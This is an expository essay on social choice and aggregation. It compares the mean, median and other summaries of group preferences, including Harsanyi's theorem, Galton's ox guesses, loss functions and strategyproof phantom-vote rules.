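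Arrow thought that comparisons of utility between people had no meaning. That is hard to accept in full, since most people would agree that a broken leg is worse for one person than a mild headache is for another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice, Sen argued that a planner who wants to rank outcomes by how good they are for society may need such comparisons, even if a voting method does not. But agreement about clear cases like the leg and the headache does not establish a common unit for every preference. Roberts (2006) adds that even when both levels and differences of utility are comparable, the available rules must ignore a range of questions about distribution.

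### Harsanyi's argument for a sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding people's utilities. It relies on how people choose between gambles. A person's *expected utility* from a gamble is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If her preferences are consistent enough, one can assign utilities to the outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. For example, if she is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C, B's utility is halfway between the utilities of A and C. Her choices between gambles determine her utilities except for the choice of zero and unit.

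Harsanyi assumed that every individual's preferences over gambles fit this pattern, and that the group's do too. His third assumption was that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + c

By the third assumption, the group's utility for a gamble can depend only on the individuals' utilities for it. An even chance of A or B gives each person the average of her utilities for A and B, and it must also give the group the average of its utilities for A and B. Other probabilities give weighted averages in the same way. A function that preserves all these averages must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant.

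Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. In the example with two people, equal weights put A first, while weights of 1 and 10 put B first, and both satisfy its assumptions. Choosing between them requires the comparison between people that Arrow rejected.

Sen's main objection, which John Weymark later developed, is that choices between gambles may not measure how well off people are. Suppose the original numbers, 3 and 1 for person 1 and 0 and 1 for person 2, measure well-being, but both people are cautious about risking it. They might choose gambles by the expected square root of their well-being. Harsanyi's sum would then add the square roots and, with equal weights, rank B above A, by 2 to 1.73, even though A produces more total well-being. So the theorem supports maximising total well-being only if one also accepts that utilities inferred from gambles measure well-being. Some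 of Harsanyi's defenders accept this, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that the group's preferences follow expected utility. Suppose two people have equal claims to something that only one of them can have, and the group thinks it equally good for either to get it. Under this assumption, tossing a coin is then no better than giving it to the first person. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, and a group that agrees with them violates Harsanyi's assumptions.

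### The mean or the median of the ratings?

The mean of a set of grades depends on the numbers assigned to them. Suppose poor, acceptable and good count as 1, 2 and 5. Three people grade one option poor, poor and good, and all three grade another acceptable. The first option has the higher mean, 2.33 against 2. If good counts as 3 instead, the first option's mean falls to 1.67 and the second wins, although nobody has changed a grade. The second option has the higher median under either scoring, acceptable against poor.

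Balinski and Laraki prove that, among the grading methods they consider, only those that pick out a grade by its position, such as the median, the lowest or the third highest, are unaffected by every relabelling that keeps the grades in order. This is a strong argument for the median when the numbers are little more than labels. Their example is Danish school grades, which ran 0, 3, 5, 6 and so on up to 11 and then 13, with numbers left out to try to make the steps equal. The argument does not apply when the numbers are real amounts, such as sums of money, because a 5 cannot then be relabelled as a 3.

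The median's disadvantage is that it can ignore nearly everybody. Rob Lanphier devised this example in 1998, with 99 voters who rate four candidates from 0 to 100:

| Voters | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 100 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 51 | 100 | 0 |
| 49 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Median | 50 | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 74.25 | 26.25 | 1.01 | 49.49 |

B has a higher median rating than A, although 98 of the 99 voters rate A above B, most of them by nearly 50 points. The other voter rates B one point above A, and her ratings are the medians because she is in the middle for both candidates.

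The example appears in *On Balinski & Laraki's "majority judgment" median-based range-like voting scheme*, a web page that campaigns for electing whoever has the highest mean rating. Its arithmetic is correct, but it selects its examples to make medians look bad, and this one is delicately balanced. If a single voter moved from one block of 49 to the other, A would win, by 100 to 52 or by 49 to 0. The page also has a less delicate case with 100 voters, modelled loosely on the US election of 2000:

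| Voters | Gore | Nader | Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| 48 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

Nader wins with a median of 30 to Gore's 20, although 97 voters prefer Gore to him. Two voters would have to move between the large blocks to prevent this. Both cases require two opposed camps of almost equal size with few people between them, which is unusual in a committee but less unusual in a country.

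The relabelling argument is a weak defence of the median here. In Lanphier's example, B would have a higher mean than A only if relabelling made the step from 50 to 51 more than 49 times as large as the steps from 0 to 49 and from 52 to 100 combined. The mean's dependence on labels matters a great deal when two options are close, as in the example with 1, 1 and 5, but hardly matters when almost everyone prefers the same option.

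In another example on the page, three friends rate pizzas from 0 to 9, and one of them cannot eat pepperoni for religious reasons. Pepperoni gets 9, 9 and 0, and mushroom gets 8, 8 and 9. Pepperoni has the higher median (9 against 8), but mushroom has the higher mean (8.3 against 6). Most people would order mushroom because they are confident that the third friend's 9 points matter more than the 1 point each of the others would lose. The mean gives the right answer here only because it is easy to compare how much the friends care.

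Balinski and Laraki could reply that their grades measure merit, not satisfaction. A judge may dislike a wine and still give it a high grade, so the differences between her grades are not gains and losses to be added up. This is a reasonable answer to the pizza example, because the friends want a pizza they can all enjoy and aren't interested in judging its merit. It is a weaker answer to Lanphier's example, because if 98 of 99 judges thought A was the better wine, they would surely object if the prize went to B.

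Median grading can also penalise people for voting. Suppose five voters give A the ratings 9, 6, 5, 3 and 0, and give B 9, 7, 4, 2 and 0. A wins with a median of 5 to B's 4. Two more voters then join, each rating A 9 and B 7. A's median rises to 6, but B's rises to 7, so B wins. The two new voters would have got the result they preferred by not voting. This cannot happen with the mean if everyone rates every option, because each new voter who rates A above B adds more to A's total than to B's.

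## What do the mean and the median each represent when people answer honestly?

The club's figures of 10, 20, 25, 30 and 90 are amounts of money, so nobody can relabel them like school grades. Choosing between the median of 25 and the mean of 35 therefore needs a different argument. One approach is to measure how far each budget is from what the members wanted.

| Member wants | Distance from 25 | Distance from 35 | Squared distance from 25 | Squared distance from 35 |
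|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 225 | 625 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 225 |
| 25 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 30 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 90 | 65 | 55 | 4,225 | 3,025 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 4,500 | 4,000 |

For any set of preferred budgets, the median minimizes the total distance to those budgets, and the mean minimizes the total squared distance.

Raising the budget from 20 one point at a time shows why the median minimizes the total distance. Up to 25, each step takes the budget one point further from the two members who want 10 and 20 and one point closer to the other three, so the total distance falls by 1. Above 25, three members want less and only two want more, so each step adds to the total. The total is therefore lowest where equal numbers of people want more and less, which is the median. Only the number of people on each side matters, so the best budget would still be 25 whether the last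 member wanted 31 or 900.

For the mean, let m be the mean of n ideal points x₁, …, xₙ, and let b be any budget. Then

(x₁ − b)² + … + (xₙ − b)² = (x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)² + n(m − b)².

Expanding the left side also gives the term 2(m − b) times the sum of the differences xᵢ − m, which is zero because the differences above and below the mean cancel. Only n(m − b)² depends on the budget, and it is zero when b equals m. For a budget of 25, the formula gives 4,000 + 5 × 10² = 4,500, as in the table.

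Gneiting (2009) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that a forecaster who has to name one figure should give the mean of the possible outcomes if the penalty is the squared error, and a median if the penalty is the absolute error. The same mathematics applies if we replace the possible outcomes with people's ideal points.

### How fast do losses grow?

If a member's loss is proportional to her distance from the budget, the median gives the smallest total loss. If her loss is proportional to the square of the distance, the mean does. Being 20 points away is twice as bad as being 10 points away in the first case and four times as bad in the second. Choosing one of these summaries because it does the least harm is therefore a claim about how fast people's losses grow. (It also assumes that equal losses count equally for different people, which is the comparison that Arrow rejected.)

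With squared losses, raising the club's budget from 25 to 35 reduces the last member's loss by 1,200 and increases three other members' losses by only 700 in total. This is because a 10-point change has a larger effect on the square of a longer distance, and her preferred budget is much farther away than theirs.

Losses can also grow in other ways. Gneiting shows that if a point too low costs more than a point too high, the best figure is a different *quantile*, a position in the ordered list other than the middle. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) discusses a mixed penalty, which grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology uses it to compare temperature and wind forecasts. These are the best budgets for the club under five assumptions:

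| How each member's loss grows with distance | Best budget |
|---|---|
| At a constant rate | 25 |
| As the square for the first 20 points, then at a constant rate | 26.25 |
| At a constant rate, three times as high if the budget is too low | 30 |
| As the square for the first 40 points, then at a constant rate | 31.25 |
| As the square | 35 |

The median depends on less exact assumptions than the table suggests. Gneiting's general result shows that it is still the best figure if losses are proportional to distance on a stretched or squeezed version of the scale. If the members think in ratios, for example, going from 10 to 20 is as big a change as going from 45 to 90, and the median of 25 still gives the smallest total distance. But with squared distances, switching to ratios moves the best budget from 35 to about 26.7.

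Choices between gambles are one kind of evidence that could show how fast losses grow. Suppose the member who wants a budget of 25 can have 45 for certain, or toss a coin between 25 and 65. Both options are 20 points off on average. If her losses are proportional to distance, she doesn't mind which she gets. If they grow with the square of distance, she should prefer the certain budget, because its loss is 400 and the average loss from the coin toss is 800.

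Voters face a similar choice when they are unsure where a party stands. *An Estimate of Risk Aversion in the U.S. Electorate* (Berinsky and Lewis, 2007) found that American voters avoid this kind of risk less strongly than squared losses imply. *The shape of utility functions and voter attitudes towards risk* (Tiemann, 2019) examined the same question in 90 post-election surveys from 44 countries and territories, in which respondents placed themselves and the parties on a left–right scale from 0 to 10. Tiemann assumed that a voter's loss is the distance to a party raised to some power, and estimated which power best explained the votes, with 1 meaning proportional losses and 2 meaning squared losses. The estimates clustered around 1, and none came close to 2.

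Tiemann cautions that the estimated power depends partly on how much weight the model gives to ideology as a whole, that the surveys cover only one dimension, and that each estimate describes an entire electorate, whose members may differ.

Losses may even level off at long distances. Conevska and Mutlu (2025), in *When Do Voters Stop Caring?*, used anonymous records of millions of ballots from the 2020 US election. They placed voters in California and Colorado on a scale by their votes on state ballot measures, then examined their votes in races for office. When two Democrats competed for the same seat in California, the more conservative voters were, the more often they left that race blank and the harder their votes were to predict. When two Republicans competed, the same was true of more liberal voters. If losses grew with the square of distance, the voters farthest from both candidates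 would care most about which one was closer to them. Conevska and Mutlu conclude that losses grow slowly near a voter's ideal point, then quickly, and then hardly at all.

With losses of this kind, neither the mean nor the median is necessarily best. Suppose a club member whose preferred budget is d points from the chosen one has a loss of 1 − exp(−d²/200), which is about 0.39 at 10 points and 0.99 at 30. The total loss is smallest with a budget of about 22.5. The member who wants 90 has almost no influence, because any budget the others would accept is almost equally bad for her.

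The evidence from elections counts against the assumption of squared losses, which is the usual reason for preferring the mean. But a voter who skips a race between two distant candidates may still be affected by which of them wins. Opinions about parties also don't show how much damage results when a club underspends on its roof. If doubling the shortfall quadruples the damage, the mean may be the right choice for that budget.

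### How much should an extreme answer count?

Suppose the club has no upper limit on its budget, and the last member asks for 9,000 instead of 90. The mean rises from 35 to 1,817, but the median stays at 25. Changing one answer is enough to raise the mean without limit, but raising the median without limit requires changing three of the five, because if three answers stay the same, the median cannot exceed the highest of them. With any odd number of people, a majority of the answers must change to move the median without limit.

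In a March letter to *Nature*, Galton (1907) similarly noted that removing one answer shifts the median by only half a place in the list but can change the mean a great deal if the list is short. Without the last member's answer, the club's median is 22.5, halfway between 20 and 25, and its mean drops from 35 to 21.25.

Galton thought this was a good reason for juries and committees to use the median. *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of Pearson's biography of him, records his complaint that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". Here, the other four members' answers have a mean of 21.25, and the last member's answer is 68.75 higher. Her answer raises the mean by a fifth of this difference, or 13.75, and would raise it by exactly twice as much if the difference were twice as large.

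The same chapter describes a way of estimating the median without asking anyone to name a figure. A chairman names two sums and asks for a show of hands from those who want less than the lower sum, something in between, or more than the higher sum. If 20 percent of a large jury want damages below £100 and 30 percent want more than £200, and opinions follow a bell curve, the median is about £162. A juror who wants a million pounds has no more effect on the result than one who wants £201.

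The objection is that the member who wants 90 may have a good reason. She may use a wheelchair and need the club to build a ramp, but her answer would still be 90, and the median would not reflect how badly the others' budget served her.

The mean is only a rough remedy, because it responds to how far away people's answers are, not to how much they care. Someone who mildly prefers 90 raises it as much as someone who desperately needs 90. If we knew how much each point mattered to each member, we could weight their answers accordingly before taking the median. This *weighted median* gives the smallest total loss when losses are proportional to distance. If each point away from her preferred budget hurts the last member four times as much as it hurts anyone else, every budget from 30 to 90 is equally good. If it hurts her five times as much, the best budget is 90. But the club would need to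 compare members' losses, and members would have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

Switching from the median to the mean can help or hurt a minority. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, count a minority as protected if a new voting rule brings the outcome closer to the minority's own median. Their theory concerns strategic voters, but we can apply the same test to honest answers. If three people want a budget of 20 and two want 80, switching from the median to the mean raises the budget from 20 to 44 and protects the two who want 80. If five people want 0, 50, 50, 60 and 60, the same switch lowers the budget from 50 to 44. The two who want 60 are worse off because the person who wants 0 is much further from the median than they are.

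People who don't yet know which side they will be on seem to give some weight to minorities with strong preferences. In an experiment by Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues, reported in *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, participants saw what gains and losses a policy might bring. Before learning their own share, they chose how large a majority the policy should need. On average, they adjusted the required majority to how lopsided the gains and losses were. Because participants chose between majority requirements, the experiment does not directly compare means with medians.

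### When the answers are estimates of a fact

If the five figures are guesses at the cost of a roof repair, the best summary is the one closest to the true cost. Galton's ox is the classic case, though the weights he published, 1,207 pounds for the median guess and 1,198 for the ox, are each off by a pound. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found that the median of the 787 guesses was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. Galton had miscopied the ox's weight in his draft, and when his subtraction didn't work, he corrected the wrong number.

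A reader named Hooker estimated the mean from Galton's summary as 1,196 pounds and wrote to *Nature* to ask about it. Galton calculated it from all the guesses and replied that it was 1,197, but he didn't mention that this was closer to the true weight than his median. Against the corrected weight, the mean was exactly right and the median was 11 pounds too high.

The mean can be exactly right even when nobody guesses correctly, so it can be more accurate than every individual. The median can't be when the number of people is odd, because it is then always somebody's guess, as the blog post *Surowiecki's Levy and Peart's Mistake* points out. At the cattle show, the mean only equalled the best competitor, since the winner had also guessed 1,197.

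The mean's accuracy was partly luck. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, so the mean of 787 similar guesses would typically vary by about 2 pounds from one crowd to another. The median's error is harder to explain by chance. Low guesses lay further from the middle than high ones and pulled the mean below the median, to the true weight. Galton distrusted extreme answers in committees, but Wallis notes that leaving out equal numbers of the highest and lowest guesses here would have made the mean less accurate.

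The competition's relevance to voters is less clear. Another reader, F. H. Perry-Coste, suspected most of the competitors were butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle. Galton replied that about 800 people were too many to be mostly experts, and that some guesses were wild, but admitted he had no facts to test this.

One competition also can't show which summary is usually more accurate. If guesses follow a bell curve centred on the truth, the mean is usually more accurate than the median. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) gives the standard comparison. With n independent guesses, each with variance σ², the mean's expected squared error is σ²/n, and the median's is about π/2 (roughly 1.57) times as large. A median of 157 guesses is therefore roughly as accurate as a mean of 100.

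A few unreliable people can reverse this. In a large group, the median's variance is about 1/(4nf²), where f is the density of guesses at the middle. A handful of wild guesses hardly changes f, but it can greatly increase the variance of the mean. Suppose most people's guesses have variance σ² and a few people are ten times as erratic, with errors that are still centred on zero:

| Share of erratic people | Variance of the mean, in units of σ²/n | Variance of the median, in units of σ²/n |
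|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| 1% | 1.99 | 1.60 |
| 5% | 5.95 | 1.72 |

One erratic person in a hundred is enough to make the median more accurate.

When guesses are skewed, the mean and median differ however many people guess. Which one is closer to the truth depends on how people err. Suppose a repair will cost £1,000, and people are as likely to guess half the true cost as double it. Guesses of £500, £1,000 and £2,000 have a median of £1,000 and a mean of £1,167, and asking more people who err in the same way will not bring the mean down to £1,000. At the cattle show, the guesses were skewed the other way, and the mean matched the truth.

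When a quantity is skewed, which forecaster did better may depend on how error is measured. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew how the price was generated and gave its true mean each day, while another gave 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had the lower average squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the constant forecaster had the lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). If the informed forecaster had given the median each day instead, their average absolute error would have been 0.86. So anyone who asks a group for its best estimate should also say what kind of error matters.

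### Other summaries and the people they protect

The *mode* is the most common answer. It gives the largest possible number of people exactly what they want, however far off the rest are. This makes sense when a near miss is no use, as when friends choose an evening to meet and each can come on only one. For options without a scale, plurality rule picks the mode of people's first choices. The club has no mode because every member wants a different figure. One could group the answers into ranges, but the result would depend on where the ranges begin. With ranges of 0–19, 20–39 and so on, three members fall in 20–39, but with 0–24 and 25–49, two fall in each.

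A *trimmed mean* leaves out equal numbers of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. Without the 10 and the 90, the club's average is 25. Trimming limits the effect of a few extreme answers and still averages several people's views, but the member who wants 10 loses her influence along with the one who wants 90. If the club left out two answers at each end, only the median would remain.

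Someone whose main concern is the worst-off member would choose 50, halfway between the lowest and highest figures:

| Budget | Total distance | Total squared distance | Largest distance for any member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90 | 4,500 | 65 |
| 35 | 110 | 4,000 | 55 |
| 50 | 155 | 5,125 | 40 |

A budget of 50 is the only one that leaves everyone within 40 points of what they want. But the members who want 10 and 90 determine it, and the other three could want anything in between without changing it. If the member who wants 90 asked for 100 instead, this budget would rise by 5 and the mean by only 2. A rule meant to protect the worst-off therefore gives Galton's cranks even more power than the mean does, unless the club can tell who is badly off from who merely has an unusual opinion.

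Multiplying people's utilities is less drastic. Suppose one option gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The mean utility is 2 for both, but if we pair each person in one half with someone in the other, each pair's product is 2 × 2 = 4 under the first option and 3 × 1 = 3 under the second. The product therefore favours equality, but large enough gains for some people can outweigh it. If the luckier half got 5 instead of 3, each pair's product would be 5 and the unequal option would win, although the other half would still have only 1.

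An advantage of the product over the sum is that it needs no common unit. Multiplying one person's utilities by 10 multiplies every option's product by 10, so the order of the options stays the same. But the product does need a meaningful zero. Utilities of 5 and 1 have a larger product than 2 and 2 (5 against 4), but if we subtract 0.75 from each utility, the products become about 1.06 and 1.56, and the equal option wins. For the club, if a member's utility is 100 minus the distance between the budget and the one she prefers, the product is highest at 30, between the median and the mean.

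### A group split between 0 and 100

Suppose a club has 500 members who want to spend nothing and 501 who want to spend 100. The median is 100. If one member changes her mind from 100 to 0, the median drops to 0, but the mean only falls from 50.05 to 49.95. The median resists extreme answers, but a small change can move it a long way if there is a wide gap between the answers in the middle of the list. Caragiannis and colleagues calculate that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the median's worst expected squared error as an estimate of a population's mean is 1/4 for large samples. This corresponds to an error of half the scale and occurs when the population is split evenly between the two ends.

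The mean is steadier but describes nobody. With equal camps, it is 50, which it would also be in two very different groups:

| What people want | Mean | Average distance from 50 | Share within 10 points of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wants 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 100 | 50 | 25 | 20% |
| Half want 0 and half want 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

Here the best budget depends on how losses grow with distance. If they are proportional to distance, every budget from 0 to 100 produces the same total loss, since whatever one camp gains the other loses. If they grow with the square of distance, 50 is best. If they level off, as Conevska and Mutlu suggest, 50 may be the worst choice, because it leaves everybody about as unhappy as they can be, while 0 or 100 would fully satisfy half the members.

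If half the members want to spend 0 and half want to spend 100, the club should report that distribution and not just one number, such as the mean of 50. The distribution takes hardly any longer to state, and it shows members that they disagree about whether to spend the money at all. They could then consider letting those who want the project pay for it themselves, which nobody is likely to suggest after hearing only that the mean is 50.

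## Which summary holds up when people answer strategically?

So far the members of the club have answered honestly. But if they know the club will take the mean, the member who wants 90 can do better by answering 100, which raises the mean from 35 to 37. If the club takes the median, no answer of hers can raise it above 25, and an answer below 25 would lower it.

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others answer. The mean is not strategyproof, but the median is if everyone's preferences are single-peaked. Without some such restriction on preferences, hardly any rule is strategyproof.

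### Rankings always leave room for strategy

In the example with 21 voters, Borda elects B with 44 points to C's 38. Six of the voters rank the candidates C, B, D, A. If four of them submit C, D, A, B instead, B drops to 36 points and C wins, an outcome all four prefer. Sometimes one voter can change the result alone. If three of the six honestly ranked B last, B and C would tie on 38, and a fourth could make C the outright winner by moving B from second place to last.

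Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that nearly every rule has this weakness. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that picks a single winner for every possible combination of rankings and under which at least three options can win. If such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, in which the winner is always one particular person's favourite among the options that can win. With only two options, majority rule is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help that option win.

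The theorem is closely related to Arrow's independence condition. The six voters preferred C to B before and after the change, so no voter's ranking of B and C changed, but the Borda ranking of them did. A voter who can change the result between two options by moving a third on the ballot has an opportunity to manipulate.

One way to prove the theorem is to turn a strategyproof rule into a ranking rule and apply Arrow's theorem to it. The ranking rule puts x above y if x wins when both are moved to the top of every ballot, with each person's order of the two unchanged. One of the two must win if the original rule is strategyproof and allows every option to win. Suppose a voter rearranges the options below x and y, and this changes the winner from x to y. If she prefers y to x, she gains by submitting the second ballot when the first is honest. If she prefers x, she gains by submitting the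 first when the second is honest. Neither can happen under a strategyproof rule, so the order of x and y depends only on how people rank those two, which is Arrow's independence condition. The ranking rule also meets Arrow's other conditions except non-dictatorship, so there must be a dictator.

Like Arrow's theorem, this one concerns what can happen on some profile. It does not show how often voters have a chance to manipulate, or whether they would know enough about the other ballots to do so.

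### Why nobody can manipulate the median

The proof for the median is much shorter. Suppose the number of people is odd, the median answer is m, and someone truthfully reports an ideal point below m. If she changes her answer to anything else up to m, the median stays at m. If she answers above m, the median either stays at m or moves further from her ideal point. The same argument applies in reverse to someone whose ideal point is above m. Someone whose ideal point is m already has what she wants.

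The argument requires only that preferences are single-peaked, so that moving the result further from a person's preferred point on the same side never makes it better for them. It holds whether or not the others have been honest, and however fast anyone's losses grow with distance.

Groups can't manipulate the median either. To raise it above 25, someone who answered 25 or less would have to answer more than 25. If everyone answered honestly, the people who want a budget above 25 have already said so, and the others don't want to raise the median.

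With an even number of people, the median is usually taken as the average of the two middle answers, which can let someone gain by misstating what she wants. If a sixth member joins the club and wants 28, the middle answers are 25 and 28 and their average is 26.5. By answering 30 she can raise the average to 27.5, which is closer to what she wants. Caragiannis and colleagues point out that always taking the lower of the two middle answers, or always the higher, prevents this.

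### Phantom votes

The median belongs to a family of strategyproof rules that Moulin (1980) described in full in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*. He assumed that the options lie on a line, that everyone has single-peaked preferences, and that people report only their ideal points. He also required the rule to treat everyone alike and to be *efficient*, meaning that no other option would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. For n people, the strategyproof rules that meet these requirements are the ones that add n − 1 fixed votes to the real ones and take the median of all 2n − 1. The rule's designer must choose these fixed votes, called *phantom votes*, before seeing anyone's answer.

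The club has five members, so it needs four phantoms. Where it puts them makes a large difference:

| Phantom votes | Result for the club | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 25 | Takes the median of the real answers |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | Takes the lowest answer |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 90 | Takes the highest answer |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | Keeps 50 unless everyone wants more or everyone wants less |
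| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 30 | Spaces the phantoms evenly |

To see why phantoms appear, suppose a strategyproof rule gives 30 when one member answers 10. She could answer 0 instead without changing the result. If answering 0 lowered it, some member with an ideal point of 10 would gain by doing so. If answering 0 raised it, a member with an ideal point of 0 would gain by answering 10. So everyone who answered below the result could answer 0 without changing it, and by the same argument everyone above it could answer 100.

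*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to show that a strategyproof rule is determined by its results when each person answers either 0 or 100. If the rule treats people alike, only the number of 100s matters, so for five people there are six results, one for each possible number of 100s. Four of these are the phantoms, and efficiency fixes the other two, because the result must be 0 if everyone wants 0 and 100 if everyone wants 100.

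Without the efficiency requirement, the designer can choose all six phantoms. Putting them all at 40 makes the result 40 whatever anyone answers, which is strategyproof only because nobody has any influence. Caragiannis and colleagues suggest a more sensible use: when people choose a temperature for their building, phantom votes could represent society's interest in saving energy.

### The mean as a game

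When the club takes the mean, the other members can respond to the one who answers 100. Suppose they take turns, and each gives the answer that brings the mean as close as possible to the budget she wants:

| Member who changes her answer | New answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35 |
| Wants 90 | 100 | 37 |
| Wants 10 | 0 | 35 |
| Wants 20 | 0 | 31 |
| Wants 25 | 0 | 26 |
| Wants 30 | 50 | 30 |

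The answers are now 0, 0, 0, 50 and 100. The first three members want less than 30 but can't answer less than 0, the last wants more but can't answer more than 100, and the member who wants 30 has it. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning nobody can do better by changing only her own answer.

The equilibrium budget of 30 is also the median of the members' true ideal points taken together with phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80. In order, the nine values are 10, 20, 20, 25, 30, 40, 60, 80 and 90, and the fifth is 30.

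Renault and Trannoy proved that when a group uses the mean of answers on a scale from 0 to 100, everyone who wants more than the equilibrium result answers 100, and everyone who wants less answers 0. If no two people have the same ideal point, at most one person gives an answer in between. With n people, the only possible equilibrium result is the median of their real ideal points and n − 1 fixed, evenly spaced points called phantoms.

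There can't be two equilibrium results. Suppose one equilibrium had a mean of 30 and another had a mean of 40. In the second, only people who want at least 40 would answer more than 0. All of those people want more than 30, so they would answer 100 in the first equilibrium. The first mean would then be at least as high as the second, but 30 is less than 40.

The phantoms come from counting the people who answer at each end of the scale. One of the club's five members wants more than 30. If she answers 100 and three others answer 0, the member who wants 30 can put the mean anywhere from 20 to 40. Three phantoms (40, 60 and 80) and one real ideal point (90) therefore lie above 30, and the other four values lie below it.

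Renault and Trannoy describe this kind of voting in real tax systems where people must pay a fixed amount but can choose where it goes. In Ontario and Saskatchewan, for example, households could direct their property taxes to either public or Catholic schools. Each school system's share of the money is then the mean of the households' choices, weighted by each household's share of the tax. French firms had a similar choice over which colleges and training programmes received their training tax. They typically gave it all to one institution, as the theory predicts, though a small firm might do the same to save trouble.

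### When does mean voting protect a minority?

In the example with three people who want 20 and two who want 80, the median is 20. If the group takes the mean and everyone answers strategically, the three answer 0, the two answer 100, and the result is 40. This is slightly less than the 44 that honest answers would give, but still much better for the minority than 20.

Renault and Trannoy give a condition that is enough to guarantee this kind of protection. On a scale from 0 to 100, the minority's percentage of the votes must be higher than the median of the whole group and lower than the minority's own median. Here the minority has 40 percent of the votes, which is between 20 and 80. The condition therefore holds for minorities that are large, and for small ones if the majority wants something extreme enough. If the minority were so large that the mean would overshoot its own median, the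 group could cap everyone's answers. (A cap has a cost, since even a unanimous group could not get more than the cap.)

When everyone has equal weight, switching from the median to strategic mean voting moves the result towards 50 or leaves it unchanged. A shift towards 50 helps moderates facing an extreme majority, but hurts a minority that wants to go further from the centre than the majority does. For example, if five people want 30, 40, 70, 80 and 90, the median is 70 but strategic mean voting gives 60, which is worse for the person who wants 90. If votes are weighted by tax payments, a poor minority also has less influence than its numbers alone would give it.

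When people answer strategically, the result can be far from the honest mean. In a large group with equal weights, the result is the number y for which y percent of people want more than y. If the result is 60, the honest mean could be as low as 36, if the 60 percent want only slightly more than 60 and everyone else wants 0, or as high as 84, if the 60 percent want 100 and everyone else wants just under 60.

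In *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, Renault and Trannoy (2011) found that if the honest mean is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, the mean of people's strategic answers must lie between about 29 and 71. For the same honest mean, the median could be almost anywhere on the scale. The mean therefore keeps some of its advantage as a compromise even when everybody exaggerates.

That advantage is less clear when the honest mean is below 25 or above 75, and even between those figures it holds only in the worst case. Renault and Trannoy describe a population in which 60 percent have ideal points spread evenly from 0 to 40 and the other 40 percent want exactly 40. The honest mean is 28 and the median is about 33, but strategic mean voting gives 40, so the median is closer to the honest mean.

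### A strategyproof substitute for the mean

The club can instead ask for honest answers, add phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, and take the median. The result is 30, the same as strategic members would have reached, but nobody has to guess what the others will do, and members who dislike exaggerating don't lose out to those who don't mind it.

More exactly, this rule is the closest strategyproof substitute for the mean because it equals the mean whenever every member wants either 0 or 100. If k of the five members want 100 and the rest want 0, the mean is 20k, and a strategyproof rule can match it for every k only if its phantoms are at 20, 40, 60 and 80. Economists call matching the mean in these cases *proportionality*. According to Jennings and colleagues, Freeman and colleagues proved that evenly spaced phantoms give the only strategyproof rule that is proportional, continuous and treats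 everyone alike. Jennings and colleagues then showed that continuity and equal treatment don't have to be required separately if the rule must be proportional for groups of every size.

The result with evenly spaced phantoms differs most from the ordinary median when a group is split. In the earlier club, where 500 members want 0 and 501 want 100, it is 50.05, the same as the mean, so one member switching sides barely changes it.

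Jennings and colleagues also found that the rule with these phantoms has the smallest expected total loss of any strategyproof rule, if losses grow with the square of distance and people's ideal points are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. Both assumptions are strong, and the surveys and ballots described earlier are evidence against squared losses in elections.

Caragiannis and colleagues reached a similar rule while studying how well one can estimate a population's mean from a sample of people who each want the estimate to be close to their own value. They considered only strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike and never go outside the range of the answers, and judged each rule by its worst-case expected squared error in a very large sample. On a scale from 0 to 1, evenly spaced phantoms reduce this error from the median's 1/4 to 1/16. On the club's scale, that means being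 off by 25 points instead of 50.

No rule of this kind can guarantee an error below 25 points. With evenly spaced phantoms, the worst case is a population in which half want 0 and half want 50. The result is 50, because half of the people want at least that much, but the mean is 25. Moving some phantoms from the upper half of the scale to the lower can reduce this error, but it creates a larger one for a different population. For example, if 70 percent of the phantoms lay below 50, a population in which 40 percent want 50 and 60 percent want 100 would get 50, although its mean is 80. Other arrangements besides even spacing also achieve 1/16.

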